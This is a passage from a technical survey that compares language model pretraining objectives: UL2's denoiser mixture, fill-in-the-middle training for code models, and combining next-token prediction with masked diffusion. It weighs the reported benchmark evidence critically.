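Long spans make the clearest difference. Adding 32-token spans to a mixture with short ones raised the one-shot XSum score from 4.1 to 10.6 and the one-shot SuperGLUE score by four points. But it lowered the fine-tuned SuperGLUE score by 0.9 points, although Tay and colleagues call the mixture with the longer spans strictly better. The best fine-tuned SuperGLUE score in the ablation, 73.7, came from a mixture that had neither long spans nor prefix language modelling and was almost useless for one-shot summaries.

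Including some prefix language modelling also improves prompted performance. In the mixture with 64-token spans, raising its share from 0% to 17% improved one-shot XSum from 7.3 to 11.5 and one-shot SuperGLUE from 38.0 to 41.3. The evidence against a larger share is weaker. Tay and colleagues conclude that 50% generally hurts, but in both pairs in the table only one-shot SuperGLUE fell substantially, while fine-tuned SuperGLUE and one-shot XSum rose slightly. Five of the eight SuperGLUE tasks are questions with two possible answers, so scores around 40 are probably close to what guessing would produce. Tay and colleagues prefer a share of about 20%, but this is also an interpolation, since they tested 17% and 25% but not 20%. They later chose a 50% share for U-PaLM, which therefore conflicts less with the results of this ablation than with the conclusion they drew from them.

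Results from two other mixtures in the ablation suggest that UL2's lead over T5 is not simply due to its larger number of loss-bearing tokens. UL2 computes its loss on about 31% of the text, and T5's span corruption on 15%. The two mixtures used only 15% corruption and a prefix share of 25%, so about 18% of their tokens were loss-bearing if the prefix objective kept UL2's usual setting. They still scored 10.1 and 10.9 on one-shot XSum, compared with 7.5 for T5. On fine-tuned SuperGLUE they scored 69.2 and 72.5, compared with 72.0 for T5, so the number of loss-bearing tokens may matter more there.

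Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. UL2's fine-tuned SuperGLUE score is 73.1 in the main comparison but 70.6 in the ablation with the same settings, although the one-shot scores agree. In the ablation, 73.1 is the score of a different mixture, which adds 32-token spans, so the discrepancy could be a mix-up. It could also be normal variation between fine-tuning runs. If 70.6 is correct, UL2 falls below T5's 72.0 and no longer beats it on all nine measures. If runs vary by 2.5 points, most of the fine-tuning differences in the ablation are too small to interpret.

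### Do the mode tokens help?

Tay and colleagues tested the mode tokens on a UL2 encoder-decoder trained on only 7 billion tokens. The XSum column here shows Rouge-1, which counts the single words a generated summary shares with the reference summary.

| Token before the prompt | XSum, one-shot | SuperGLUE, one-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 38.3 |
| R (regular span corruption) | 13.5 | 38.5 |
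| S (prefix language modelling) | 11.6 | 38.5 |
| X (extreme span corruption) | 8.9 | 38.7 |

The paper emphasises that using the right or wrong token can change the XSum score by 48%, which is the difference between using no token and using the X token. Using the best token instead of none improves the score by only 2%, so in this test the tokens mattered mainly because a wrong one lowered the score.

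The ranking doesn't match the intended roles either. R, the mode meant more for acquiring knowledge, was the best token for writing summaries. X was the worst, although U-PaLM labels the corresponding token "NLG", for natural language generation. Before instruction tuning, the team trained UL2 for another 100,000 steps without mode tokens, because the instruction data contained none. They found this extra training useful.

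### Results at one billion parameters

Tay and colleagues repeated part of the comparison using encoder-decoders of about 1 billion parameters and a causal decoder of about half that size, trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Model | SuperGLUE, fine-tuned | XSum, fine-tuned | SuperGLUE, one-shot | XSum, one-shot | SGD, one-shot | ToTTo, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | 62.3 | 30.2 | 36.4 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
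| T5 | 84.7 | 35.6 | 29.4 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| UL2 | 83.3 | 35.9 | 45.4 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 7.8 |

UL2 now falls 1.4 points below T5 on fine-tuned SuperGLUE, but it leads on all the one-shot tests and, by small margins, on the other fine-tuned tasks. At this size, the mixture's advantage over span corruption is almost entirely in prompting.

The causal decoder's results look suspicious. The larger model has three times as many parameters as the smaller one and trained on about 16 times as much text, yet the fine-tuned SuperGLUE score rose only from 62.2 to 62.3. With a similar increase in size and data, T5's score rose from 72.0 to 84.7. A problem with the causal model's training or fine-tuning seems more likely than a real limit on its performance, so this baseline can't show how UL2 compares with a well-trained causal model.

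### The 20-billion-parameter model

Tay and colleagues then trained an encoder-decoder with 19.5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of C4, using the same seven denoisers. They admit that they gave little thought to its exact size, and they did not intervene when the loss occasionally spiked. More importantly, they trained no model of this size on a single objective. They compared their model only with published models that differ in size, data or architecture. These comparisons show that a UL2 model can perform well at this scale, but not how much the mixture contributed.

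After fine-tuning, the model matched or beat the best published result on about 50 tasks. The procedure favoured this outcome because the team fine-tuned successive checkpoints during pretraining and stopped working on a task once they had reached the record. In addition, some of the earlier records came from much smaller models.

The next table shows results from prompting alone. The T5 model had additional training on prefix language modelling. Tay and colleagues consider PaLM 8B roughly equal to UL2 in compute.

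| Test | UL2 20B | T5 11B, adapted | PaLM 8B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, zero-shot | 63.0 | 52.5 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| XSum, one-shot (Rouge-2) | 8.6 | 2.3 | 7.9 | – |
| MMLU, zero-shot | 39.2 | 27.5 | – | – |

The claim that UL2 outperforms GPT-3 on zero-shot SuperGLUE depends on one task. GPT-3's average includes a score of 0.0 on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Since guessing would score 50%, the zero must come from a problem with the prompt or the scoring. Without WiC, GPT-3 averages 70.0 and UL2 64.9, and even the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 reaches 65.3. Tay and colleagues report an average of 65.2 for UL2 on all eight tasks, but they chose the best checkpoint for each task. With a single checkpoint, UL2 is slightly behind PaLM 8B.

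ST-MoE-32B, a Google model trained only on span corruption, fits the pattern from the small models. It has the highest fine-tuned SuperGLUE score in the paper, 93.2 compared with UL2's 90.7, and the lowest zero-shot score, 47.6. It differs from UL2 in many other ways, including having over ten times as many parameters.

On one-shot XSum, UL2's Rouge-2 score, which counts matching word pairs, is more than three times that of the adapted T5, while its Rouge-L score is less than twice T5's. UL2 also does slightly better than PaLM 8B. This is encouraging because UL2 was trained only on C4, which Tay and colleagues consider a less effective corpus than PaLM's.

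They also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. On five sets of arithmetic problems, this raised the average from 13.5% to 15.3%. Adding a calculator raised it to 27.2%, and taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 36.0%. On five common-sense tests, chain-of-thought prompting alone raised the average from 37.8% to 48.1%, although accuracy on one of them fell. Tay and colleagues suggest that the mixture may have made these gains possible at 20 billion parameters, but they report no comparison that could show this.

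The closest thing to a control is the comparison between Flan-UL2 and Flan-T5-XXL, which went through the same instruction-tuning procedure. Flan-UL2 averaged 49.1 and Flan-T5-XXL 47.6 across MMLU and a set of difficult reasoning tasks, each with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Flan-UL2 has almost twice as many parameters, which could easily account for the 1.5-point difference. Flan-T5 had also trained on 100 billion tokens of prefix language modelling before its instruction tuning, so it isn't a pure span-corruption model.

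### Why causal training came last here and first elsewhere

Tay and colleagues call causal training the worst configuration and recommend at least prefix language modelling or a UniLM-style mixture. Wang and colleagues, however, found the causal decoder best for zero-shot prompts immediately after pretraining. The raw scores conflict less than these conclusions. On one-shot SuperGLUE, Tay and colleagues' causal decoder beats the prefix encoder-decoder and both span-corruption models, and it has the lowest C4 loss of any single-objective model. Both studies also find causal models weak after fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, only the prefix decoder ranks differently between the two studies. It is 3.3 points ahead of the causal decoder in Tay and colleagues' one-shot test and 0.7 points behind in Wang and colleagues' larger suite.

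The overall rankings differ partly because the studies measure different things. Four of Tay and colleagues' nine measures are fine-tuned tasks, and three are one-shot writing tasks, on which their causal decoder scored close to zero. Wang and colleagues average zero-shot accuracies, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and include LAMBADA, which strongly favours causal models. A model can choose the right answer from a list without being able to write one in the expected form. Objectives that divide text into an input and a target may teach a small model something about that form.

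Differences in attention explain little of the disagreement, because both studies compared a causal decoder with a prefix decoder, which reads its input bidirectionally. Scale probably explains more, since Wang and colleagues' decoders were 29 times as large and trained on five times as many tokens. A model with 167 million parameters can do so little from a prompt that its score may depend mostly on whether its output happens to have the right format.

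Later results also indicate that writing tasks don't generally put causal models at a disadvantage. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* did not test a mixture of objectives, but its causal decoders led before fine-tuning on benchmarks that included translation and mathematical problems, which require written answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this lead came more from the close match between next-token prediction and the tests than from greater ability, which would explain why it largely disappeared after instruction tuning.

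### Later tests and Tay's own reassessment

According to Blouir and colleagues' summary of the evidence on UL2 and a later variant that adds causal language modelling, mixtures can beat next-token training on many tasks, and any losses tend to be small. In the code experiments by Nijkamp and colleagues, however, UL2's original settings did clearly worse than causal training.

For *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang and colleagues converted already trained decoders into seven encoder-decoders with 29 million to 17 billion parameters. They trained one version of each on the UL2 mixture and another on prefix language modelling. When they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned models on SuperGLUE, UL2 was better in six of seven cases. On benchmarks for instruction-tuned models, prefix language modelling was better in five of seven, scoring 46.4 against UL2's 42.4 for the model with 2 billion parameters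 per stack. But only the prefix models also learned from another model's predictions, so their lead may not come from the objective. In the T5Gemma 2 comparison, UL2 did better despite the same disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the weights of a UL2 model and a prefix model, which gave similar or much worse results, and left joint training on both objectives to future work.

UL2 training can also waste compute on padding. *OpenBA-V2* (2024), which describes compressing a 15-billion-parameter model trained with UL2, estimates that about 40% of the tokens in UL2 training are padding. It reports similar performance from a modified mixture with almost no padding. The amount of padding depends on the implementation, but a comparison that matches only the number of training steps can hide this waste.

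In a 2024 blog post, *What happened to BERT & T5?*, UL2 co-lead Yi Tay writes that denoising objectives are "pretty insufficient" on their own, because few tokens count toward the loss and the unusual format makes few-shot prompting awkward. He recommends them almost exclusively as a complement to causal language modelling. This is a considerable change from UL2, which had no separate causal objective.

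Tay also suggests that bidirectional attention helps a lot in small models but is generally optional in large ones, though he describes the evidence as mostly anecdotal. Bidirectional attention still helped in Zhang and colleagues' Gemma experiments at 2 billion parameters per stack, where keeping the encoder's attention causal lowered the average score by 4.1 points before instruction tuning and by 4.7 points after it.

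## Adding fill-in-the-middle to next-token training

By 2024, Yi Tay was recommending denoising objectives mainly as a complement to causal language modelling. Developers of code models had already adopted one such complement, fill-in-the-middle. It keeps the next-token objective, causal attention and architecture, and changes only the order of the text in some training documents. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a model worse at left-to-right generation.

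### Why code editors need the text after the cursor

Programmers often work in the middle of a file, where the code after the cursor can determine what belongs at the cursor. Bavarian and colleagues show a model completing "from sym" to import a prime-number test, a completion it could infer only from the code below.

A model that receives only the text before the cursor has no information about where to stop, and may repeat code that already exists further down. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) notes that training on infilling alongside next-token prediction lets a model complete code at the cursor without additional fine-tuning.

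### The transformation on a three-line function

Take this Python function:

```
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)
```

Fill-in-the-middle training cuts a document at two random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix. Suppose the document is a function that averages the list `xs`, the middle is its second line, and its last line uses a variable called `total`. A model given only the first line could write `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`, which is correct but means the existing last line never runs. A model also given the last line can infer that the middle has to define `total`.

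There are two common orders for the parts. The words in parentheses stand for marker tokens.

| Order | Training sequence |
|---|---|
| Prefix, suffix, middle (PSM) | (prefix) `def mean(xs):` (suffix) `return total / len(xs)` (middle) `total = sum(xs)` (end) |
| Suffix, prefix, middle (SPM) | (prefix) (suffix) `return total / len(xs)` (middle) `def mean(xs):` `total = sum(xs)` (end) |

To fill a gap, the editor supplies the sequence up to the missing line, and the model writes until it produces the end marker. In the SPM row, the suffix marker comes directly after the prefix marker, so the sequence looks like a PSM example with an empty prefix. Bavarian and colleagues chose this form so that training in one order would help with the other.

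SPM is also faster in an editor. A transformer can store its calculations for text it has already processed, but when the programmer types another character before the cursor, the stored results for the suffix remain valid only if the suffix comes first. Models with 844 million parameters trained on both orders did slightly better with SPM prompts, correctly filling in 59.5% of missing single lines compared with 55.0% with PSM prompts. A model trained only on SPM almost always failed with PSM prompts.

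Unlike span corruption and prefix language modelling, this method computes the loss on every part of the document. Preliminary experiments by Bavarian and colleagues suggested that this is crucial for preserving left-to-right ability. Within each part, the model still predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and only the context from the other parts changes. With prefix $P$, middle $M$ and suffix $S$, and ignoring the markers, the PSM loss is

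$$-\log p(P) - \log p(S \mid P) - \log p(M \mid P, S),$$

whereas the usual order gives

$$-\log p(P) - \log p(M \mid P) - \log p(S \mid P, M).$$

A perfectly consistent model would have the same total loss on a document in either order. In practice, the total loss was higher for rearranged documents at every model size, although the loss on the middle alone was lower because the model could use the suffix. Bavarian and colleagues argue that infilling is harder than continuing a text because the model has to connect to a given ending and stop at the right point. Their models often kept writing past that point or repeated the suffix.

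The cuts fall between characters, so they can split a word, as happens when a programmer asks for a completion halfway through a name. On tasks with randomly placed gaps, models trained with cuts only between lines succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 10.2% for cuts between tokens and 32.1% for cuts between characters. When the gap was a single line, the three success rates were within four percentage points of each other.

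### The evidence that infilling is free

Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. At every size, they trained one model with half the documents rearranged and one with none, both on Python code and on the general text used to train GPT-3, for a total of 32 models. Within each pair, the loss on ordinary left-to-right text was practically the same, even though the infilling model had seen only half of its documents in their original order.

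Benchmark scores also matched within the margin of error. The code benchmark was HumanEval, with 400 sampled answers per problem. The eight general-text benchmarks covered common sense, reading comprehension and text completion, and six of them used few-shot prompts.

Bavarian and colleagues trained more models on 50 billion tokens, varying the rate of rearranged documents between 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. The left-to-right loss was noticeably worse only at 100%, and the rate had no apparent effect on HumanEval scores. Infilling improved as the rate rose to 90%. At 6.9 billion parameters, raising the rate from 50% to 90% increased success at filling random gaps from 52.1% to 55.1%. They recommend a rate between 50% and 90%, applied from the start of pretraining, because a finished model needs a lot of extra training to catch up.

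Bavarian and colleagues found that higher fill-in-the-middle rates barely changed the loss on infilling but clearly improved the share of gaps the models filled correctly. Matching losses can therefore also hide a real difference in left-to-right writing, so for code the claim depends heavily on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. Bavarian and colleagues acknowledge that infilling models might do worse on untested benchmarks.

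### CodeGen2's experiments

The CodeGen2 models were trained on an even mixture of causal language modelling and span corruption, but the conclusion that infilling is "not a free lunch" comes from a different experiment. Nijkamp and colleagues trained a causal decoder on next-token prediction and PSM infilling, following Bavarian and colleagues' settings. They expected to confirm that adding infilling does not harm left-to-right performance, but the model's first-attempt score on HumanEval was about one point lower than that of a model trained only on next-token prediction. The models in these experiments had about one billion parameters and solved roughly 7 to 10% of the problems, so one point is a substantial part of the score.

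They also tested whether bidirectional attention over a prefix helps. They trained the two models below on the same mixture of causal language modelling and span corruption. The last two rows show accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Test | Causal attention | Prefix attention |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Filling a single line | 43.4% | 39.1% |
| Filling several lines | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| XSum summaries, one-shot (Rouge-L) | 10.3 | 9.8 |
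| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| Detecting faulty code | 63.5% | 64.0% |

Prefix attention clearly helped only on BoolQ, and much smaller encoder-only models did better than either model on language-understanding tasks like it. Prefix attention also showed no meaningful advantage on XSum when examples were added to the prompts. Nijkamp and colleagues therefore kept causal attention for the released models.

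| CodeGen2 size | HumanEval | Filling a single line | Filling several lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10.3% | 53.4% | 23.4% |
| 3.7B | 14.9% | 65.7% | 33.5% |
| 7B | 19.1% | 68.7% | 38.9% |
| 16B | 20.5% | – | – |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on all three tests than InCoder, an earlier infilling model of similar size, which reached 15.2%, 66.7% and 34.6%. Nijkamp and colleagues write that their mixture preserves zero-shot performance, but they give no scores for matching models trained only on next-token prediction. The table therefore shows that the recipe works, but doesn't measure how much its span corruption reduces performance.

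CodeGen2 also uses file-level corruption, which applies span corruption to each file separately. Training sequences have a fixed length, so developers often join several short files into one sequence, with a marker at each boundary. If span corruption ignores the boundaries, a gap can cover the end of one file, the marker and the beginning of the next. The remaining text then looks like a single program with two unrelated halves, and the model has to fill the gap with the end of one file and the beginning of another.

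For their main models, Bavarian and colleagues also keep each rearrangement within one document. They cut the text into windows before rearranging it. Cutting afterwards can leave a long document's middle in a different window from its prefix or suffix, and the model then learns nothing about infilling from that example. Cutting first improved infilling at every model size.

### Whether the two results conflict

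Both teams tested rearrangement rather than span corruption and used HumanEval, and CodeGen2's test models were well within the range of sizes that Bavarian and colleagues covered, so none of these factors explains the disagreement. The two results conflict, but over a very small effect. If a model solves about 10% of HumanEval and answers each problem once, the standard error of its score is over two points. Sampling many answers reduces that uncertainty but not the variation between training runs, and Nijkamp and colleagues report no repeated runs.

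*SantaCoder* (2023) independently tested fill-in-the-middle with 1.1-billion-parameter models trained on Python, Java and JavaScript. It followed Bavarian and colleagues' recommendations closely, with a 50% rate, character-level cuts and both orders. The table shows how often at least one of 100 attempts solved a problem. MBPP is another set of short programming problems.

| Language | HumanEval, next-token only | HumanEval, with infilling | MBPP, next-token only | MBPP, with infilling |
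|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 37% | 35% | 55% | 54% |
| JavaScript | 37% | 33% | 65% | 64% |
| Python | 39% | 36% | 68% | 67% |

The infilling model was worse in all six comparisons, and *SantaCoder* concludes that infilling slightly reduces performance. However, all six comparisons come from one pair of training runs, so they are not independent evidence. Together with CodeGen2's result, they make a small loss in performance at a 50% infilling rate more likely than no loss.

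The training data may be part of the explanation. Bavarian and colleagues trained their code models only on Python, the language of HumanEval. In CodeGen2's experiments, prefix attention did no lasting harm in a long Python-only run but lowered scores when Python was a small part of the data. Python-only training could also hide harm caused by infilling, although neither team tested this.

### Where the gaps fall

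The strongest evidence of a drawback comes from Gong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code*. They trained three one-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, mostly code in many languages. They trained one with only next-token prediction and the other two with infilling at a 70% rate, using a different method to choose the middle section for each of the two.

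In one of them, the gaps were random stretches of characters, which could start halfway through one line and end halfway through another. In the other, 90% of the gaps followed the syntax of the code and the rest were random. For the syntax-based gaps, a parser turned each file into a tree, and each gap covered one or more complete branches, such as an expression, an if statement or several neighbouring lines.

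HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are HumanEval and MBPP with stricter tests. The last two columns come from SAFIM, a benchmark in which the missing parts are complete pieces of code.

| Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+, few-shot | Filling control-flow code | Filling library calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token only | 15.9% | 34.5% | 31.0% | 48.1% |
| Random gaps | 11.6% | 31.5% | 36.1% | 56.1% |
| Mostly syntactic gaps | 15.9% | 35.3% | 41.2% | 60.3% |

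With random gaps, the model solved 19 HumanEval+ problems instead of 26, and about 11 fewer MBPP+ problems. This drop disappeared when the gaps were mostly syntactic. Gong and colleagues suggest that random cuts break up coherent code and put misleading boundaries into the training text. If so, the drop in performance depends on where the gaps fall as well as on how many documents have them.

This contradicts Bavarian and colleagues' finding that random gaps are harmless even at a 90% rate. Gong and colleagues trained on ten times as many tokens as the earlier rate experiments, and on many languages, so the harm may appear only with longer training or more varied code. They repeated the comparison at 8 billion parameters, where syntactic gaps scored 37.8% on HumanEval+ and random gaps 32.3%. This comparison had no matching next-token model, so it confirms only that the choice of gaps matters.

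Syntactic gaps also have a drawback. Without the 10% of random gaps, the model learned to fill in only complete pieces of code and failed when a gap began or ended partway through one.

### The rate in other code models

Several later code models use fill-in-the-middle rates no higher than the minimum that Bavarian and colleagues recommend. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) used 50%, and according to Gong and colleagues, its developers saw a significant drop in performance at higher rates. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), from Infosys, compared rates of 15% and 30% while continuing to train a 2.5-billion-parameter model on code. On MBPP, the model scored 28.9% at the lower rate and 29.4% at the higher one. On HumanEval, it scored 15.9% and 15.2%, a difference of one problem.

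The Infosys team also tested code reasoning with CruxEval, in which a model must predict a program's input or output. The higher rate raised scores from 12.1% to 14.3% for inputs and from 17.5% to 18.4% for outputs. The team chose 25% as a compromise. The comparison included no model trained without infilling, so it can't show whether either rate raised or lowered performance overall.

The fill-in-the-middle rate can be too low for infilling itself. A bug caused the largest model in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), with 15 billion parameters, to train for most of the run at a lower rate than its developers intended. It filled in 48.4% of missing Python lines exactly, compared with 59.1% for the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family.

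None of the matched experiments found that infilling pretraining clearly improves left-to-right generation. *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares 15 models and concludes that it does, but those models differ in more than their pretraining objective.

### General language tasks and repeated text

Outside code, there is weaker evidence that adding fill-in-the-middle training lowers performance. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared two 3-billion-parameter models trained on about 103 billion tokens, 95% web text and 5% books. One was trained only with next-token prediction. For the other, half the web documents and all the book excerpts were rearranged for fill-in-the-middle training. The two models scored nearly the same on eight general tasks, which agrees with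 Bavarian and colleagues' results for general text.

Researchers have studied few-shot ability less. Bavarian and colleagues found no loss on their six few-shot language benchmarks. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, random gaps lowered few-shot MBPP+ scores by three points. Neither study compares zero-shot and few-shot scores on the same tasks, so they don't show whether infilling changes how much examples in the prompt help.

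Models with equal benchmark scores can also differ in what they memorise. Von Arx and Dieudonné repeated book excerpts up to 128 times in training, then gave each model 100 tokens of a passage and measured the probability it assigned to the exact next 32. By their threshold, the next-token model had memorised 3,279 passages and the infilling model 2,230. At 128 repetitions, however, the infilling model had memorised more. Its training excerpts were cut differently at each repetition, which may explain why its exact recall developed more slowly but kept growing.

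Varying the cuts might also help a model keep learning from repeated text. Nijkamp and colleagues suggested that span corruption has this effect after training CodeGen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for five passes over the same data. It scored 28.4% on HumanEval, versus 18.8% for the same-sized CodeGen2. But it also trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 400 billion, with a different learning-rate schedule, so the contribution of span corruption is unknown.

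In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested fill-in-the-middle more directly, with a 150-million-parameter model and only 75 million tokens of web text. Trained on next-token prediction alone, the model reached its lowest loss on unseen text, 4.015, after 16 passes over the data and then got steadily worse. With half the sequences rearranged for infilling, its lowest loss was slightly lower, at 3.947, also after 16 passes, but by pass 40 it was worse than the model trained without infilling.

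Other changes to the same training worked better. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841 and delayed it to pass 28. Chen and colleagues attribute infilling's poor result to its format, which differs from the left-to-right text used in the test. Infilling may also have done poorly because it rearranges the parts of a text without changing the text within them, so the model can still memorise most tokens from the few words before them.

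## Next-token prediction combined with masked diffusion

Fill-in-the-middle did little to prevent overfitting in Chen and colleagues' model. Overfitting occurs when the loss on unseen text rises while the loss on the training text keeps falling. Masked diffusion protects better against it, but models learn more slowly with it, so Samuel and Charpentier combine it with next-token prediction. The combination also gives the model a second way to generate text, by filling in several tokens at once. The mixture could therefore make a model more capable or only faster, and these gains need separate evidence.

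### The trade-off in a small experiment

Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model on each objective, using the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model processed about 328 million tokens, or six and a half passes over the data. The next-token model's loss on unseen stories reached its minimum of 1.589 after 14,000 of the 20,000 steps, then rose to 1.622 by the end. The diffusion model's loss fell from 3.509 at the halfway point to 3.412 at the end and was still falling. The two losses measure different tasks, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Training took 108 minutes for the next-token model and 113 for the diffusion model.

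Vicentino trained each model only once and ran no benchmarks. The diffusion model also had 31.6% more parameters, but larger models normally overfit sooner, so the extra parameters probably don't explain the diffusion model's resistance to overfitting.

The next-token model also varied its openings less than the diffusion model did. Of its 1,000 stories, 99.8% began with the word "Once", and only 3.3% had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% for the diffusion model. This isn't clearly an advantage for diffusion, since "Once upon a time" is the most likely opening in the training data and the diffusion model's samples often began in the middle of a scene. The models were close on most other measures of variety.

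### One network with two modes

A masked model normally predicts a hidden token at the position of the mask, while a next-token model predicts each token at the position before it. Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, removed this mismatch by shifting the masked predictions one position to the left, using an earlier technique called masked next-token prediction. Their model, GPT-BERT, is the forerunner of the dual-objective models they trained a year later.

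| | Next-token mode | Masked mode |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Thank you for inviting me to" | "Thank you for (mask) me to" |
| Attention | Causal | Bidirectional |
| Prediction at "for" | "inviting" | "inviting" |
| Positions that count toward the loss | All | Those just before a mask |

In both modes, the output at "for" predicts the word that follows it. The network therefore needs no additional parameters or separate output layers, and switching modes changes only the input and the attention mask.

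Samuel and Charpentier prove that the shift does not limit what bidirectional transformers can compute, because extra layers can move every output one position to the left. The first token has no position before it, but it is always a fixed start marker. Since the proof allows extra layers, it doesn't rule out a small disadvantage for a network of fixed depth.

### GPT-BERT and the BabyLM challenge

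Charpentier and Samuel built GPT-BERT for the 2024 BabyLM challenge, a competition that limited training text to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. Their larger model had 119 million parameters and processed about 31 billion tokens, or roughly 200 passes over its corpus. GPT-BERT used masked language modelling with a masking rate that fell from 30% to 15%, rather than full masked diffusion.

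GPT-BERT won both text tracks. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) concludes that combining the two objectives clearly improves on single-objective baselines. Charpentier and Samuel are more cautious about these baselines, because the organisers had trained them with a smaller budget. After fine-tuning, GPT-BERT scored 81.5 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 77.9 for the masked model it was based on, but the two models also differed in architecture and training text.

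Better evidence comes from an experiment that varied only the shares of the two objectives. When the models read the test text in both directions, those trained with at most 12.5% next-token prediction did best. When they read it from left to right, those trained with 25% and 50% next-token prediction did best. A model trained entirely on next-token prediction was therefore not the best even at that task, possibly because it had seen the same data so many times.

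Charpentier and Samuel also tested in-context learning, using prompts with 20 worked examples of labelling film-review sentences as positive or negative. Always choosing the more common label would score 51.8%. With causal attention, both single-objective models scored below that, while every mixture scored 0.5 to 5.7 points above it. The best mixture used 75% next-token prediction, far more than the 6% they chose for their competition entry. An accuracy of about 57% is poor, so this is only weak evidence that mixing these objectives helps a model learn from examples.

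### Fifty models and the best weight

For *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier replaced masked language modelling with masked diffusion and used much more compute. They minimised the weighted loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}},$$

where $\alpha = 1$ is pure next-token training and $\alpha = 0$ is pure masked diffusion. Each of 256 devices handled a single objective, so $\alpha$ could be any multiple of 1/256.

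The experiments used 50 models with 470 million parameters, each trained on 32 billion tokens of web text, counting repeats. The amount of unique text varied. With 128 repetitions, for example, a model trained on the same 250 million tokens 128 times.

The models then answered zero-shot multiple-choice questions from nine tasks covering grammar, science, common sense and general knowledge. Samuel and Charpentier rescaled the scores so that 0 corresponds to guessing and 100 to a perfect score. In next-token mode, they compared the probabilities of the possible answers directly. In bidirectional mode, they masked the tokens of each answer in turn and added up the log-probabilities. They tried both one mask and six and kept the better score for each task, which slightly inflates all the bidirectional results.

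The table shows average scores for the best $\alpha$ at three levels of repetition. In the prefix column, the models use bidirectional attention over the question only, a setup they were not trained with.

| Repetitions | Best $\alpha$ | Next-token training only | Both objectives, causal | Both objectives, prefix | Masked diffusion only, bidirectional | Both objectives, bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
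| 1 | 63/64 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | – | – |
| 32 | 3/4 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 21.4 | 25.3 |
| 128 | 1/8 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 | 21.0 | 23.0 |

The two single-objective columns show the trade-off. Next-token training did much worse as the text became more repetitive, while masked diffusion scored almost the same with 32 and 128 repetitions. At both repetition levels, the mixture beat masked diffusion in bidirectional mode and next-token training in causal mode.

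With a single pass over the data, replacing 1/64 of next-token training with masked diffusion did not measurably hurt the model's performance in causal mode. The apparent gain of 0.8 points is too small to count as an improvement. More than half of it comes from one 500-question test, on which the mixture answered about 15 more questions correctly, and pure next-token training scored higher on four of the nine tasks. Samuel and Charpentier describe the differences at high values of $\alpha$, the share of next-token training, as negligible. In bidirectional mode, however, models with $\alpha$ between 15/16 and 255/256 did substantially better than models trained only on masked diffusion. Samuel and Charpentier suggest that next-token prediction provides most of the learning, and that a little masked diffusion is enough to teach the model to use context from both sides.

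For text repeated up to 16 times, they recommend an $\alpha$ of about 63/64. For more than 32 repetitions, they recommend choosing $\alpha$ so that next-token training covers the data about 16 times, which means an $\alpha$ of 1/4 for 64 repetitions and 1/8 for 128. In their experiments, more than 32 next-token passes led to overfitting and fewer than 8 to undertraining. The rule is approximate, since the best setting at 32 repetitions gives 24 next-token passes.

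The training code multiplied the next-token loss by two, a factor that Samuel and Charpentier later recognised as a mistake and removed from the formula. With $\alpha = 1/8$, next-token prediction therefore received an eighth of the text but 22% of the loss weight. A developer who uses the recommended values with the corrected formula will train a somewhat different mixture from the original.

The large gap at 128 repetitions also overstates the practical benefit, because the next-token model's score of 9.4 comes from the end of a run that had overfitted long before. A developer with so little text would stop training earlier, although the reported results include no score for an earlier stopping point.

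None of the 50 models received worked examples in its prompt, so the results don't show whether this mixture improves few-shot learning. The small GPT-BERT test remains the most direct evidence.

### Stronger regularisation as an alternative

Like masked diffusion, weight decay helps prevent overfitting. It shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step, which makes text harder to memorise. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether masked diffusion had looked so good on repeated text because researchers had compared it with next-token models that used too little weight decay.

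The models were trained on 100 million unique tokens of web text. Earlier comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1 for both objectives, but the best values for next-token training were between 0.4 and 3.2, depending on model size. The table shows the loss on unseen text.

| Training | 140M parameters | 257M parameters | 664M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
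| Masked diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Masked diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
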